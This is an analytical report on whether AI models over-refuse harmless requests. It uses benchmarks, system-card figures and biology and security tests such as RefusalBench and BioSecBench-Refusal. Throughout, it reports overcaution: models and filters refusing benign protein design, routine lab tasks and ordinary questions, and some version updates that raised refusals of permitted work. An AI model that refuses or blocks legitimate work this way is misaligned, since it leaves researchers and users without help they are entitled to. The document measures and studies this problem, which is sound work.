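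### Training for safe partial answers

A developer can also change what a restriction makes the model do. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI replaced training that taught models either to comply or to refuse. The newer method lets a model give the safe part of an answer. During reinforcement learning, each answer gets a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both between 0 and 1, and the reward r is their product:

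r = h × s

The reward is a helpfulness score, h, multiplied by a safety score, s. To use invented scores, a detailed but dangerous answer might get h = 1 and s = 0, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might get h = 0.1 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.1. A general explanation that leaves out the dangerous details might get h = 0.6 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.6. Training therefore favors offering safe, useful information over a bare refusal.

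The researchers tested the method by training two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their type of safety training. Another model graded their answers to about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The version trained on safe partial answers was safer on dual-use requests but slightly less safe on malicious requests about illegal activity. Its safe answers were slightly more helpful than the other version's on harmless and dual-use requests, and much more helpful on malicious ones, where it offered warnings and alternatives.

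Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, compared the two versions' answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal behavior. They rated 90% of the new version's answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained version. They found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained version more helpful in 30%; the rest were ties. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, some of them harmless, the two versions were equally safe, and the new one scored about half a point higher on a four-point helpfulness scale.

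This is among the best evidence that a developer can reduce a restriction's burden on harmless requests without dropping it. But a lower refusal count after such a change could overstate the benefit to users. One of the paper's examples asks for the current, battery and wiring needed to set off a firework charge from 25 meters. OpenAI's o3, trained to refuse, gave the figures but refused a more suspicious-sounding request for the same information. GPT-5, trained to give partial answers, withheld the figures even for the first wording and offered safety standards and a checklist for suppliers instead. o3's answer to the first wording would have served a licensed fireworks technician better. Counting GPT-5's partial answer as a success would hide this loss, while counting it as a refusal would ignore the useful part. Yuan and colleagues avoided the problem by rating helpfulness, but whether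 a partial answer is enough still depends on what the user needs.

### The missing experiment

All of these comparisons involve one change, or a few prompt changes that had to pass a test. The accumulation claim is about a developer who keeps adding restrictions, perhaps ten over two years. Several studies have trained models over more than one round, but to answer other questions.

In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) added three safety "patches" in turn to Llama 2, against toxic language, gender bias and harmful requests. Each patch was a short string of learned values placed before the user's text. After the first patch, the model gave toxic answers to 43% of a set of provocative prompts. After all three, that figure was back up to 85%, although the model now responded safely to 94% of harmful requests. The later patches had largely erased the effect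 of the first. If ordinary retraining works similarly, old restrictions could fade without anyone removing them. The experiment comes close to a
 controlled test of over-refusal, but the researchers did not measure whether the model refused more harmless requests after each patch.

*Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* (2025) trained a model against new attacks in two rounds, each time restarting from the original model and using all the data collected so far. This resembles a developer keeping its old safety examples. However, the training data also included XSTest prompts to prevent over-refusal, so the study tested the restrictions and the remedy together. *ReSI* (2026) uses repeated rounds of safety training and includes a score that appears to come from XSTest. *Safin-1.5* (2026) explains that in each round, the system collects successful attacks, tries training methods on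 a small scale and selects an update. Because the method and the mix of data can change every round, a change in over-refusal can't be traced to the added restrictions.

A direct test would start with one model and a fixed body of ordinary training data. Researchers would choose ten restrictions modeled on real incidents and write the same number of harmful examples and refusals for each. They would then train several series of models:

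| Series | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Retrain from the start each round, keeping all earlier restrictions | Measures accumulation in the training data |
| Continue training the latest model on the new restriction alone | Tests whether old restrictions fade |
| Add ordinary examples in place of each restriction | Separates the effect of restrictions from that of extra training |
| Train on each restriction by itself | Shows whether the separate effects add up |
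| Add matching harmless examples with each restriction | Tests the remedy |

After every round, all the models would answer the same harmless requests, some close to each restriction and others unrelated to any. They would also answer harmful requests so that the researchers could calculate d′ and c. Repeating each series with the restrictions in a different order would prevent one unusually broad restriction from looking like a trend.

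Detecting a rise in the refusal rate from 0.5% to 0.6% with the usual statistical standards takes about 86,000 harmless requests per model if each model gets a separate sample. Giving every model the same requests would reduce that number, as would choosing harder requests, which produce larger differences.

In the first series, the refusal rate should keep rising if each restriction makes the model refuse different harmless requests, and level off if the restrictions affect the same ones. In the second series, it might not rise at all, because each new restriction could displace an older one. The researchers should finish by retraining the model several times, each time leaving out the examples for one restriction, to find out whether the refusals linked to those examples disappear.

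For written rules, a developer could run most of this experiment without training a model. Anthropic could replace the restrictions in Claude's system prompt with neutral text, one at a time and then in groups, and send the same harmless and harmful prompts to every version. The results would show how much of the 0.38-point increase for Opus 5 each rule caused.

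## Benchmark results for successive model versions

Nobody has published the ten-restriction experiment, but researchers have sent the same harmless requests to successive versions of a model and compared how many each one refuses. These comparisons can show whether over-refusal has risen overall, but not how much any single restriction contributed, because the results reflect everything the developer changed between versions, including better training as well as new restrictions.

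### How a test is built and scored

Models answer most harmless requests, so a random sample produces too few refusals to study. Test writers instead use harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. Paul Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 of these by hand for XSTest, published in 2023, including a question about Harry Potter's criminal history.

Cui and colleagues automated the writing of test prompts for OR-Bench. They had Mixtral, an open model with few safety restrictions, write 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories, such as violence and privacy. Mixtral then rewrote each prompt into five milder ones that should be harmless but might still provoke a refusal. Three other models voted on whether each rewrite was safe, and about 80,000 passed. The researchers also kept 600 harmful prompts so that a model can't do well by answering everything.

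The voters were GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Cui and colleagues also tried Claude 3 Opus, but dropped it because it judged too many prompts unsafe. Some of Claude's refusals on the test may therefore reflect disagreement with the panel about what is harmless. Cui and colleagues argue that a model's ability to judge prompts is separate from its tendency to refuse them. Gemini 1.5 Pro's results support this, since it refused 88% of the hardest prompts even though it was on the panel that had passed them as safe.

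The panel also wrongly passed 16% of the prompts that experts considered harmful. Cui and colleagues estimate from this that up to 1.8% of the 80,000 accepted prompts, or about 1,400, are harmful. These are too few to distort the overall rate much. They could matter more in the hard subset, roughly 1,300 prompts that several leading models had refused, because models are more likely to refuse harmful prompts. A perfect model might therefore refuse some of the hard subset.

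Youden's J is the share of harmful prompts a model refuses minus the share of harmless prompts it refuses. A model that refuses 98% of harmful prompts and 20% of harmless ones scores 0.98 − 0.20 = 0.78. One that refuses 98% of harmful prompts and 91% of harmless ones scores 0.07, although the two look equally safe on the harmful prompts. A model that refuses everything scores 0, as does one that answers everything.

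J gives the two errors equal weight, though they are rarely equally bad. It also depends on how hard each set of prompts is. OR-Bench's hard subset contains harmless prompts chosen because models refused them, but its harmful prompts were not selected in a similar way. A J calculated from the two sets will therefore understate how well a model separates ordinary requests.

### Versions from 2023 and 2024

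Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou made one of the first comparisons between versions in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). They put 100 sensitive questions to the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models. GPT-4 answered 21% of them in March and 5% in June, while GPT-3.5 went from 2% to 8%. GPT-4 had become more restrictive, but a chatbot isn't supposed to answer these questions directly, so the results provide little evidence about over-refusal.

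OR-Bench measures over-refusal, and its results differ by company. Between March 2023 and January 2024, GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusal rate on the hard subset fell from 57.4% to 12.7%. It also became less safe, with the January version refusing only 62% of the harmful prompts, for a J of about 0.49. Meta's largest Llama 2 model refused 96.0% of the hard subset, compared with 37.7% for the Llama 3 model of the same size and 3.0% for its Llama 3.1 successor. The later Llama models also answered harmful prompts more often.

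Google's models changed in the opposite direction. Gemini 1.0 Pro refused 9.7% of the hard subset, while Gemini 1.5 Pro refused 88.0% and also refused many more harmful prompts. OpenAI had a smaller reversal in 2024, when GPT-4o's refusal rate rose from 6.7% in the original version to 13.0% in the August update. Its refusal rate for prompts about privacy rose from 10.6% to 22.6%.

Claude 2.1 refused 99.8% of the hard subset, compared with 73% of the full set. Claude 3 Opus refused 91.0% of the hard subset and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 43.8%. The way the researchers chose the prompts probably exaggerates this fall. If they chose prompts partly because a model refused them, that model's refusal rate on those prompts has to be high, and a later model not used in the selection will look better even if it is equally cautious. Still, Anthropic's own tests also showed Claude 3.5 refusing less than Claude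 3, so at least part of the improvement was real.

*No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested how often 16 open models refused harmless tasks when told to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a Black person or a Christian. On one of the three tasks, rating how offensive a text is, the refusal rate fell from 87.4% in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 to 6.1% in Llama 3.1, and from 17.3% to zero between two large versions of Alibaba's Qwen. But it rose in Google's Gemma, from 0.2% in the 7-billion-parameter model to 13.2% in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

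Nearly all of Gemma 2's refusals depended on the assigned identity. Without one, the 9-billion-parameter model refused about 0.03% of requests to rate offensive text, so it was not reluctant to rate such text in general. OR-Bench, which assigns no identities, is better evidence that Gemma became more cautious overall. The older model refused 26.3% of the hard subset, and the two Gemma 2 models refused 62.0% and 80.0%.

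### The same prompts in 2026

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) is mainly about persuasion, but as a first step, 7,664 prompts from ten public tests, including OR-Bench's hard subset, were sent to six commercial models in August 2026. The table lists those results beside the earlier ones to extend the comparison.

| Developer | Hard subset refused, earlier models | Hard subset refused, August 2026 |
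|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 2.1: 99.8%; Claude 3 Opus: 91.0%; Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 43.8% | Claude Haiku 4.5: 32.8%; Claude Opus 5: 6.2% |
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo (January 2024): 12.7%; GPT-4o (August 2024): 13.0% | GPT-5 mini: 25.9%; GPT-5.6 sol: 9.9% |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Pro: 9.7%; Gemini 1.5 Pro: 88.0% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 19.3%; Gemini 3 Flash: 7.0% |

Anthropic's refusal rates fell steeply. OpenAI's larger model refused about as often as its predecessors had in 2024, while GPT-5 mini refused about twice as often as they had. Google reversed most of the increase seen in Gemini 1.5, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still refused about twice as many prompts as Gemini 1.0 Pro.

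Differences of a few percentage points in this table mean little. Cui and colleagues used GPT-4 to grade the hard subset, whereas Jordan counted a response as a refusal only when two grading models from other companies both labeled it one. This difference in grading probably makes the 2026 rates slightly lower. The prompts had also been public for two years, so developers could have trained on them. Neither factor could easily explain a drop from 91.0% to 6.2%, but a third factor explains some of it.

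The 6.2% for Opus 5 covers only refusals the model wrote itself. Anthropic's safety classifier blocked another 17.4% of the prompts, so a user would have received no answer to 23.6% of them. On XSTest, the model refused one of 250 harmless prompts and the classifier blocked three. Across all 7,664 prompts, which included some harmful ones, filters blocked 794 requests to Opus 5, 146 to GPT-5.6 sol and at most 41 to either Gemini model.

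From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Opus 5, the model's own refusal rate fell by about 86%, from 43.8% to 6.2%. With the classifier included, the rate fell by about 46%. The second figure is closer to what a customer would notice, but it assumes that no filter affected Claude 3.5 Sonnet's result.

### Graders and partial answers

Early studies often detected refusals by searching for set phrases, as *UniSAFE* does. This worked well enough at first. Cui and colleagues found that its results differed from GPT-4's grading by 2.4 percentage points for one version of GPT-3.5 and 1.2 points for Llama 3.

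Searching for refusal phrases works much less well on newer models, because they write differently. Across all of Jordan's prompts, a phrase search put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8%, while the grading models put it at 20.9%, because GPT-5 mini often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers anyway. The phrase search undercounted Opus 5's refusals, at 7.0% compared with the graders' 11.5%, because Opus 5 tends to refuse in a conversational tone. A researcher who relied on phrases would conclude that GPT-5 mini refused almost five times as often as Opus 5, when the true ratio was less than two. The same mistake could create a false trend between two versions of a model that differ only in how they phrase their responses.

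Grading models make errors too, and these matter most when refusals are rare. Let r be the true refusal rate, s the share of refusals that the grader recognizes, and f the share of real answers that it mistakes for refusals:

measured rate = r × s + (1 − r) × f

Suppose a model refuses 0.1% of harmless prompts, and the grader correctly labels 95% of refusals but mislabels 0.2% of answers as refusals. The measured refusal rate would be about 0.29%, nearly three times the true rate. If the true rate were 20%, the measured rate would be 19.2%, which is close enough for most purposes. A small change in a low refusal rate may therefore be due to grader error, especially if the new version writes longer or more qualified answers.

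Jordan sent refused prompts back to each model four more times to see whether it would sometimes answer. The share of these prompts that GPT-5.6 sol sometimes answered ranged from 1.1% to 29.1%, depending on how Jordan treated borderline replies that the two graders had labeled differently.

Many of these borderline replies are partial answers. Counting them as answers can hide what a model withheld, as the fireworks example showed. It can also make a model seem less safe than it is. On JailbreakBench, a test with about 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones, GPT-5.6 sol refused 70.1% of the harmful prompts and 5.0% of the harmless ones, for a J of 0.65. The smaller GPT-5 mini scored 0.83. But GPT-5.6 sol may have answered some of the remaining harmful prompts with harmless general information, and refusal counts alone don't distinguish those replies from dangerous ones.

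The wording of a request affects whether a model refuses as much as its subject does. Jordan took 265 requests that models had refused on some attempts but not others, all for something usable such as instructions or code, and rewrote them as requests for an explanation of the same topic. The models answered 263 of the rewritten requests every time. A refusal rate counts all the original refusals equally, although a student who wanted to understand the topic may have needed only one more message, while a programmer who needed the code may have found an explanation no substitute.

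### Tests that go out of date

XSTest is now too easy for most leading models. In August 2026, the six that Jordan tested refused between one and seven of its 250 prompts. A model that refuses only one prompt has almost no room to improve its score. The test can still show whether refusals increase as restrictions accumulate, but only on the topics its prompts cover. For example, a new restriction on song lyrics wouldn't affect the score if no prompt asked for lyrics.

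Models still refuse many harmless prompts on newer tests. The six models refused between 15.2% and 45.2% of FalseReject's 1,187 harmless prompts, which were designed to be difficult. Comparing an old model's result on a hard test with a new model's result on XSTest would show a large improvement that reflected only the choice of test.

Public prompts also become less useful as tests when developers train on them. The *Lifelong Safety Alignment* study, for example, trained its model partly on XSTest. A model can learn to answer those prompts without getting better at handling similar ones.

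*Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs* (Pu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by generating new prompts for each model, aimed at whatever it currently refuses too readily. Its benchmark, OverBench, collects 450,000 such prompts from 25 models. Tailoring prompts to each model helps find new weaknesses but makes trends harder to measure, because prompts chosen to trigger refusals in one version will make that version look worse than the others.

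A developer could reduce the bias by testing each version on the other's prompts. Suppose the old version refuses 60% of the prompts written to make it refuse, and the new version refuses 50% of its own set. Those figures aren't comparable. But if the old version refuses 20% of the new version's prompts and the new version refuses 10% of the old version's, neither was tested on prompts written against it, and the new version probably refuses less.

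### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic publishes a safety report, called a system card, with each major model. The card includes an over-refusal rate, which is the share of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects that the model refuses. The table lists these rates in order of model release, measured without a system prompt or Anthropic's real-time filters.

| Model | November 2025 card | July 2026 card | September 2026 card |
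|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.13% | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.05% | | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.23% | | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | | 0.35% | |
| Claude Fable 5 | | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | | 0.59% | 0.59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | | | 0% |

The first column shows the clearest increase. Opus 4.5 refused 23 of every 10,000 harmless prompts, compared with 5 for Sonnet 4.5, released two months earlier. The extra refusals were mainly of prompts about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking, and Opus 4.5 refused more often when it reasoned at length before answering. However, Sonnet is a separate, cheaper line of models. Opus 4.5's refusal rate was less than twice that of Opus 4.1, its predecessor in the same line.

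Results in different columns of the table are not directly comparable, because Anthropic changes the test. It introduced harder safety assessments with Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and no model appears in both the first and second columns. The drop from 0.23% for Opus 4.5 to 0.09% for Opus 5 may reflect an improvement or only a difference between the tests. Linking the two results would require the cards for the models released in between, since each card compares a new model with some older ones.

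Three models in the table have the same rate in the July and September cards, so it seems safe to compare Opus 4.8, which appears only in July, with Fable 5.1, which appears only in September. The rate without a system prompt fell from 0.35% for Opus 4.8 to zero for Fable 5.1 in about three months.

The link is less secure for the rates measured with the Claude app's system prompt. Opus 4.8 refused 0.55% in July and Fable 5.1 refused 0.34% in September. Fable 5 appears in both cards, but its rate rose from 0.49% to 0.59%. If whatever caused that rise would have affected Opus 4.8 in proportion, its September rate would have been:

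0.55% × (0.59 ÷ 0.49) ≈ 0.66%

Opus 5 also appears in both cards, with a rate of 0.47% in each, so using it to link them would leave Opus 4.8 at 0.55%. Either way, Fable 5.1 refused fewer harmless prompts.

Anthropic attributes changes in older models' results to routine updates of the test, but the changes for Fable 5 may have another cause, a stricter system prompt. Between the two cards, the share of harmful prompts it answered safely in the app rose from 98.51% to 99.54%, and it also refused more harmless prompts. A stricter prompt would explain both changes, and why the figures for Opus 5 didn't move.

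Some of the differences in the table are too small to interpret. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 differ only in their filters, which Anthropic left out of the test, yet they scored 0.03% and 0.01%. Fable 5.1 scored zero, but its true rate may not be exactly zero. Anthropic's margins of error suggest that it graded tens of thousands of answers for each model. If it found no refusals in 30,000 answers, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.01%.

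Fable 5.1 also gave more harmful answers. Without a system prompt, it responded safely to 94.67% of harmful prompts, compared with 96.94% for Fable 5. If safe answers are counted as refusals, Youden's J was 0.971 for Opus 4.8, 0.969 for Fable 5, 0.963 for Opus 5 and 0.947 for Fable 5.1. By that measure, these models got slightly worse as their over-refusal fell, because they had almost no over-refusal left to remove and any loosening led to more harmful answers.

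Part of that decline may reflect strict grading. Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 came from prompts about illegal drugs. In one case the model declined to give an injection dose but described how to make injecting safer. Anthropic counted many such answers as harmful even when they discouraged drug use, though some health workers would consider them useful. With the app's system prompt, which discourages such detail, Fable 5.1 had a J of about 0.99, slightly better than Fable 5's.

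Claude Opus 5.5, released on September 22, seems to continue the pattern. Anthropic reports that it rarely refused harmless requests and responded safely to slightly fewer harmful ones than Opus 5, again mainly because of prompts about illegal drugs.

### Contested speech

People disagree about which political and social requests a model should refuse, so these requests need separate treatment. In April 2025 TechCrunch reported that OpenAI's models had become more likely over time to refuse political prompts, according to data from SpeechMap, which later retested grok-4-fast for xAI. The GPT-4.1 models, then the newest, were slightly more permissive but still refused more often than one OpenAI model released in 2024.

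xAI's models show how quickly such a trend can reverse. Grok 3 answered 96.2% of SpeechMap's prompts in that report, against an average of 71.3% for all models. Later in 2025 grok-4-fast scored far lower, until the system prompt revision described earlier brought it back to about the same level. A chart with one point per model could show either a sharp decline or almost none, depending on the week of the test.

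*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) repeatedly queried models from OpenAI and DeepSeek on more than 400 social issues and found evidence of policy changes that the companies had not announced. A company can change what a model refuses without changing its version name, so the name is an imperfect label for what a user gets.

In a small comparison of Claude versions, part of his main experiment, Jordan asked the models 60 questions about which institution of a certain kind deserved some criticism, such as having an undeserved reputation, and told them to name just one. Claude Opus 4.5 complied in 6.5% of trials, Opus 4.8 in 3.7% and Opus 5 in 29.3%. Jordan had kept only questions that Opus 5 refused at least once in a preliminary round, which should have lowered its score, so the increase in compliance is probably real.

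It is less clear whether this is an improvement. Jordan had two AI graders examine Opus 5's reasons for refusing, and they agreed that for 53 of the 60 questions the reason was a lack of knowledge, so any answer would be a guess. A model that names a company anyway has a lower refusal rate but may be making an accusation it can't support. Tests of contested speech usually treat compliance as success, which is debatable for questions like these.

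Earlier messages in a conversation can affect compliance more than the model version does. On the same 60 questions, asking a harmless factual question first made all nine models in the experiment less likely to give an opinion. Gemini 3.1 Pro's compliance fell from 24.7% to 0.7%. Opus 5's compliance rose to 65.8% when the request followed a more extreme version, which the model usually declined at least in part. The harmless opening question didn't reduce compliance on prompts taken from the public tests. Nearly all the rates quoted so far come from single messages, but people often reach a contested question partway through a conversation.

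### Whether over-refusal has risen

The evidence doesn't support a general rise in over-refusal. On harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, models from Anthropic, Meta and Alibaba refuse far less than they did in 2023 or early 2024. Refusal rates for OpenAI's larger models fell early on and have shown no clear trend since, while rates for Google's models rose sharply in 2024 before coming most of the way back down. Rates also rose in Gemini 1.5, Gemma 2, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5, but later releases from the same companies mostly reversed these increases. Several 2026 models have some of the lowest rates in the record, whereas they should have had some of the highest if every version had kept its predecessor's refusals and added more.

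The comparison between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 comes closest to a direct test of whether added restrictions increase refusals. Anthropic lengthened the app's system prompt by about a quarter for Fable 5.1, adding restrictions and dropping none of the main ones. Yet in the September card, the refusal rate in the app fell from 0.59% to 0.34%, a difference well outside the margins of error. The underlying model also changed, but both versions refused almost nothing without a system prompt. The longer prompt must therefore have caused fewer refusals in Fable 5.1 than the shorter one did in Fable 5, perhaps because Anthropic wrote the rules more precisely or because the model applied them with better judgment.

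This result doesn't show that every new restriction avoids over-refusal. The largest additions to the prompt were the copyright rules. If Anthropic's 16 policy areas don't include copyright, the figures leave out cases like a parent's failed request for a birthday banner.

A bigger reservation is that Anthropic's falling refusal rates describe the model alone, without the classifiers outside it. On OR-Bench's hard subset, the classifier was responsible for almost three-quarters of the requests that Opus 5 failed to answer, so users have received only part of the model's improvement. Even so, the combined rate of 23.6% is lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 43.8%, so refusals of this kind of prompt have more likely fallen than risen since 2024.

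For a firmer answer, researchers would need to send a private, unchanging set of harmless prompts to the complete product each time a developer changes the model, the system prompt or a filter. They can't reconstruct the results later. Eight of the nine model names in Jordan's study refer to whatever version the company is currently running, so repeating the August 2026 test next year would measure a different system.

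## Refusals in biology and security work

The newest Claude models refuse very few harmless requests on broad tests of sensitive subjects. But those tests mostly use short questions, not the detailed tasks that professional biologists and security engineers give to a model. Developers have also recently added their widest filters in these two fields. Over-refusal could therefore rise for specialists even as it falls for most people.

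### The same task on three proteins

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) measured refusals of 141 protein-design requests, arranged in 47 sets of three. Each set applies one task, with small differences in wording, to three proteins of increasing risk. In one set, the task is to design a protein that binds tightly to a target. The benign version names a human protein, the borderline version a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, and the dual-use version a bacterial toxin that the US government controls. Because the task stays the same, differences in refusals within a set should mostly reflect how dangerous the target seems.

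In May 2026 the researchers sent each request five times to 19 models, with a short system prompt describing a helpful computational biology assistant. Models from other developers graded the replies. The table gives results for eight of the 19. J here is the refusal rate on dual-use requests minus the rate on benign requests.

| Model | Benign refused | Borderline refused | Dual-use refused | J |
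|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 91.9% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 0.13 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 0.00 |

Across all three risk levels, refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 to 94.6% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. Kimi refused work on human proteins almost as often as work on toxins. Grok 4.20 best distinguished between the two, though it ranked only seventh for total refusals.

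Heavy over-refusal was limited to Kimi, GPT-5.5 and the four Claude models in the test. The other 13 models refused 6% or fewer of the benign requests, but some of them also rarely refused harmful ones. The study included 15 requests that openly sought help with causing harm, and Llama 3.3, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused only one of 75 attempts. The study found no difference between American and Asian models, though it included too few models to rule one out.

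J is a valid measure only if a model should refuse the dual-use requests, which is doubtful here because a protein that binds to a toxin might neutralize it. When Weidener and colleagues replaced the dual-use requests with the 15 openly harmful ones, Gemini 3.1 Pro's J rose from 0.13 to 0.92. The lower score may be because Gemini treated research on dangerous organisms as usually legitimate, or because it failed to detect the danger. Gemini also gave only partial answers to 64% of the dual-use requests, which a count of refusals leaves out.

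### The change at Claude Opus 4.7

For the Claude models, J is the same under both definitions, because all four refused every dual-use request and every openly harmful one. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 behaved almost identically. Opus 4.7 then refused 23 requests that Opus 4.6 had usually answered, and answered none that Opus 4.6 had usually refused. Twenty-one of those 23 concerned human proteins with no known biosecurity risk. J fell from 0.67 to 0.23.

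The RefusalBench results are unusually clear evidence that Opus 4.7 blocked more harmless work than Opus 4.6, but much weaker evidence that the change had no benefit. Opus 4.6 already refused all the dual-use requests, so Opus 4.7 could not score better on them. A developer might also tighten a filter to stop attackers who disguise their requests, and RefusalBench doesn't test disguised requests.

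The next version, Opus 4.8, reversed part of the increase. It refused 57% of the benign requests, with a J of 0.43, according to *RefusalBench*, an online table that the researchers' company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, keeps up to date. Two of the three grading models had changed by then, but this probably matters little for Claude, because a content filter blocked most of the refused requests and left the graders nothing to judge. Over the four versions from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.8, the benign refusal rate was 33%, 33%, 77% and 57%, so a biologist who moved from the first to the last would have met many more refusals.

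The same table shows the Chinese developer MiniMax going from 6% with its M2.7 model to 21% with M3. The change of graders could explain more of the difference in this case.

### Filters or the model's own reasoning

Weidener and colleagues attribute Claude's refusals to the "access path", meaning everything a request passes through in a company's service, including filters. After adjusting for task type and risk level, they found that the odds of refusal were about 21 times as high through Anthropic's service as through the others. Because the study covered so few models, the true figure could plausibly be from 6 to 78.

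Of Claude's 2,223 refusals, 2,218 were labeled as safety-policy refusals. This is some evidence that Claude did not weigh each request, which would probably have produced more varied reasons. However, the scoring rules automatically assigned this label to at least some blocked replies, which may explain part of the uniformity.

The 15 openly harmful requests provide better evidence. All of Claude's refusals of these requests were content-filter blocks, with no explanation from the model.

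The researchers also tried four other system prompts on 36 requests and five models. One prompt described the user as a credentialed biomedical researcher, and another instructed the model to refuse when in doubt. The two Claude models' overall refusal rates changed by at most 6.7 percentage points. The other three models' rates changed by 27 to 87 points, mainly because of the prompt to refuse when in doubt. System prompts should affect refusals made by the model itself but may not affect those made by a separate filter. Context still had some effect on Claude, since Sonnet 4.6's refusal rate for benign requests ranged from 42% to 62%.

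Refusals varied with the type of task, so whatever blocked these requests did more than look for the names of dangerous organisms. For human proteins, the Claude models refused 10% of requests to predict a structure and 84% of requests to design an enzyme. For borderline organisms, they refused every request in seven of the eight task types, but only 35% of requests to write analysis code. This pattern is consistent with a policy against giving practical help with protein engineering. But the researchers didn't vary individual words, so particular terms that occur in design requests could also explain it.

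### Hazards hidden in data files

A person planning to misuse a toxin would probably not name it in the prompt. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 107 tasks written by 14 specialists. Of these, 61 are routine tasks from published research, and 46 are fictional tasks that conceal a hazard, usually in an attached file. For example, one task is to plan the production of a protein, and only the sequence file shows that the protein is toxic.

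The researchers ran ten models in 16 configurations, each pairing a model with a harness, the software that lets it open files and run commands. Across configurations, 7% to 74% of attempts at routine tasks ended in a refusal, compared with 1% to 62% of attempts at tasks with a hidden hazard. Nearly every configuration refused routine work more often than hazardous work, which would make J negative.

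The test's design partly explains this result. Routine tasks are full of words such as "pathogen", while the hazardous tasks were written to avoid obvious warning signs. A filter that reads only the request can't detect a toxin in a file it hasn't opened. The negative J therefore doesn't measure how filters perform on undisguised requests, which they may catch very well. It does suggest that such filters burden legitimate researchers more than a careful attacker.

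In most configurations, filters blocked more requests than the models themselves refused. With GPT-5.5, a filter blocked 40% of routine tasks and the model refused another 4%. Configurations that refused more routine tasks also refused more hazardous ones, with a correlation of 0.91. Wintermute and colleagues infer that surface wording triggers refusals on both kinds of task. The correlation would also arise if some companies were stricter about biology in general.

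In a second version of each task, the model had to judge whether the work was acceptable instead of doing it. GPT-5.5 and Grok caught 14.5% to 19.6% of the hidden hazards in this version, compared with 13% in the first version. But GPT-5.5 itself also refused more of the routine tasks (20%). Filters had already blocked so many requests that the study had few model decisions to examine.

Both benchmarks depend on a disputed boundary between routine and dual-use work. Wintermute and colleagues class designing a protein that binds cobra toxin as routine, because it resembles antivenom research. In RefusalBench, a similar request about a bacterial toxin counts as dual-use, and refusing it raises a model's score. Wintermute and colleagues treat refusals as a measure of strictness, without claiming that an ideal model would accept all their routine tasks. They note that models that refuse this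 work apply stricter safeguards than the journals that published it.

### Tests after the August 2026 biology change

LatchBio, a company that helped build BioSecBench-Refusal, tested Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, the day of its release. The model used the narrower biology filter that Anthropic had introduced in August. LatchBio still found that refusals were the dominant pattern across 10,552 runs. Fable 5.1 answered 7 of the 100 tasks in one benchmark, TxBench-PP, and refused every task that required a long series of steps.

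Refusals depended strongly on the subject. Fable 5.1 almost always refused work on how viruses evade immunity or bacteria resist drugs. It also refused some less obviously risky work, such as interpreting how genetic variants affect a patient's response to medicine. It never refused tasks about model organisms such as zebrafish and mice, and seldom refused to write code for cleaning data.

These results are compatible with Anthropic's figure of 85% fewer biology fallbacks, because the August change mainly helped people with everyday questions. LatchBio did not publish results for the older filter on the same tasks, so its test can't show whether the change helped researchers slightly or not at all. The test also predates Fable 5.2, for which Anthropic reported a further cut.

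As of September, Anthropic listed biology among the filters with its lowest false positive rates. LatchBio's results seem to conflict with this because Anthropic and researchers would define a false positive differently. Anthropic's policy is to send professional life-science research to a weaker model, so it would consider blocking a harmless drug-discovery task correct, while a researcher would consider it over-refusal. A developer can therefore report a more accurate filter even when a whole profession sees little improvement.

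Refusals also depended on the harness. On SpatialBench-Verified, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in the Pi harness and 16.8% in Claude Code. Opus 5, however, had refused more often in Claude Code than in Pi on every benchmark outside biosecurity. A harness adds its own instructions and can present files differently, so the filter may receive different text. Someone who tested an old version in Pi and a new one in Claude Code could see refusals fall by two-thirds even if the filter hadn't changed.

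Outside the biosecurity tasks, most blocks came after Fable 5.1 had started work. It had typically run four commands by then, and in 40% of cases it had opened a data file in a format biologists use for single-cell measurements. A block at that point can waste that work, so LatchBio recommends switching on a fallback model.

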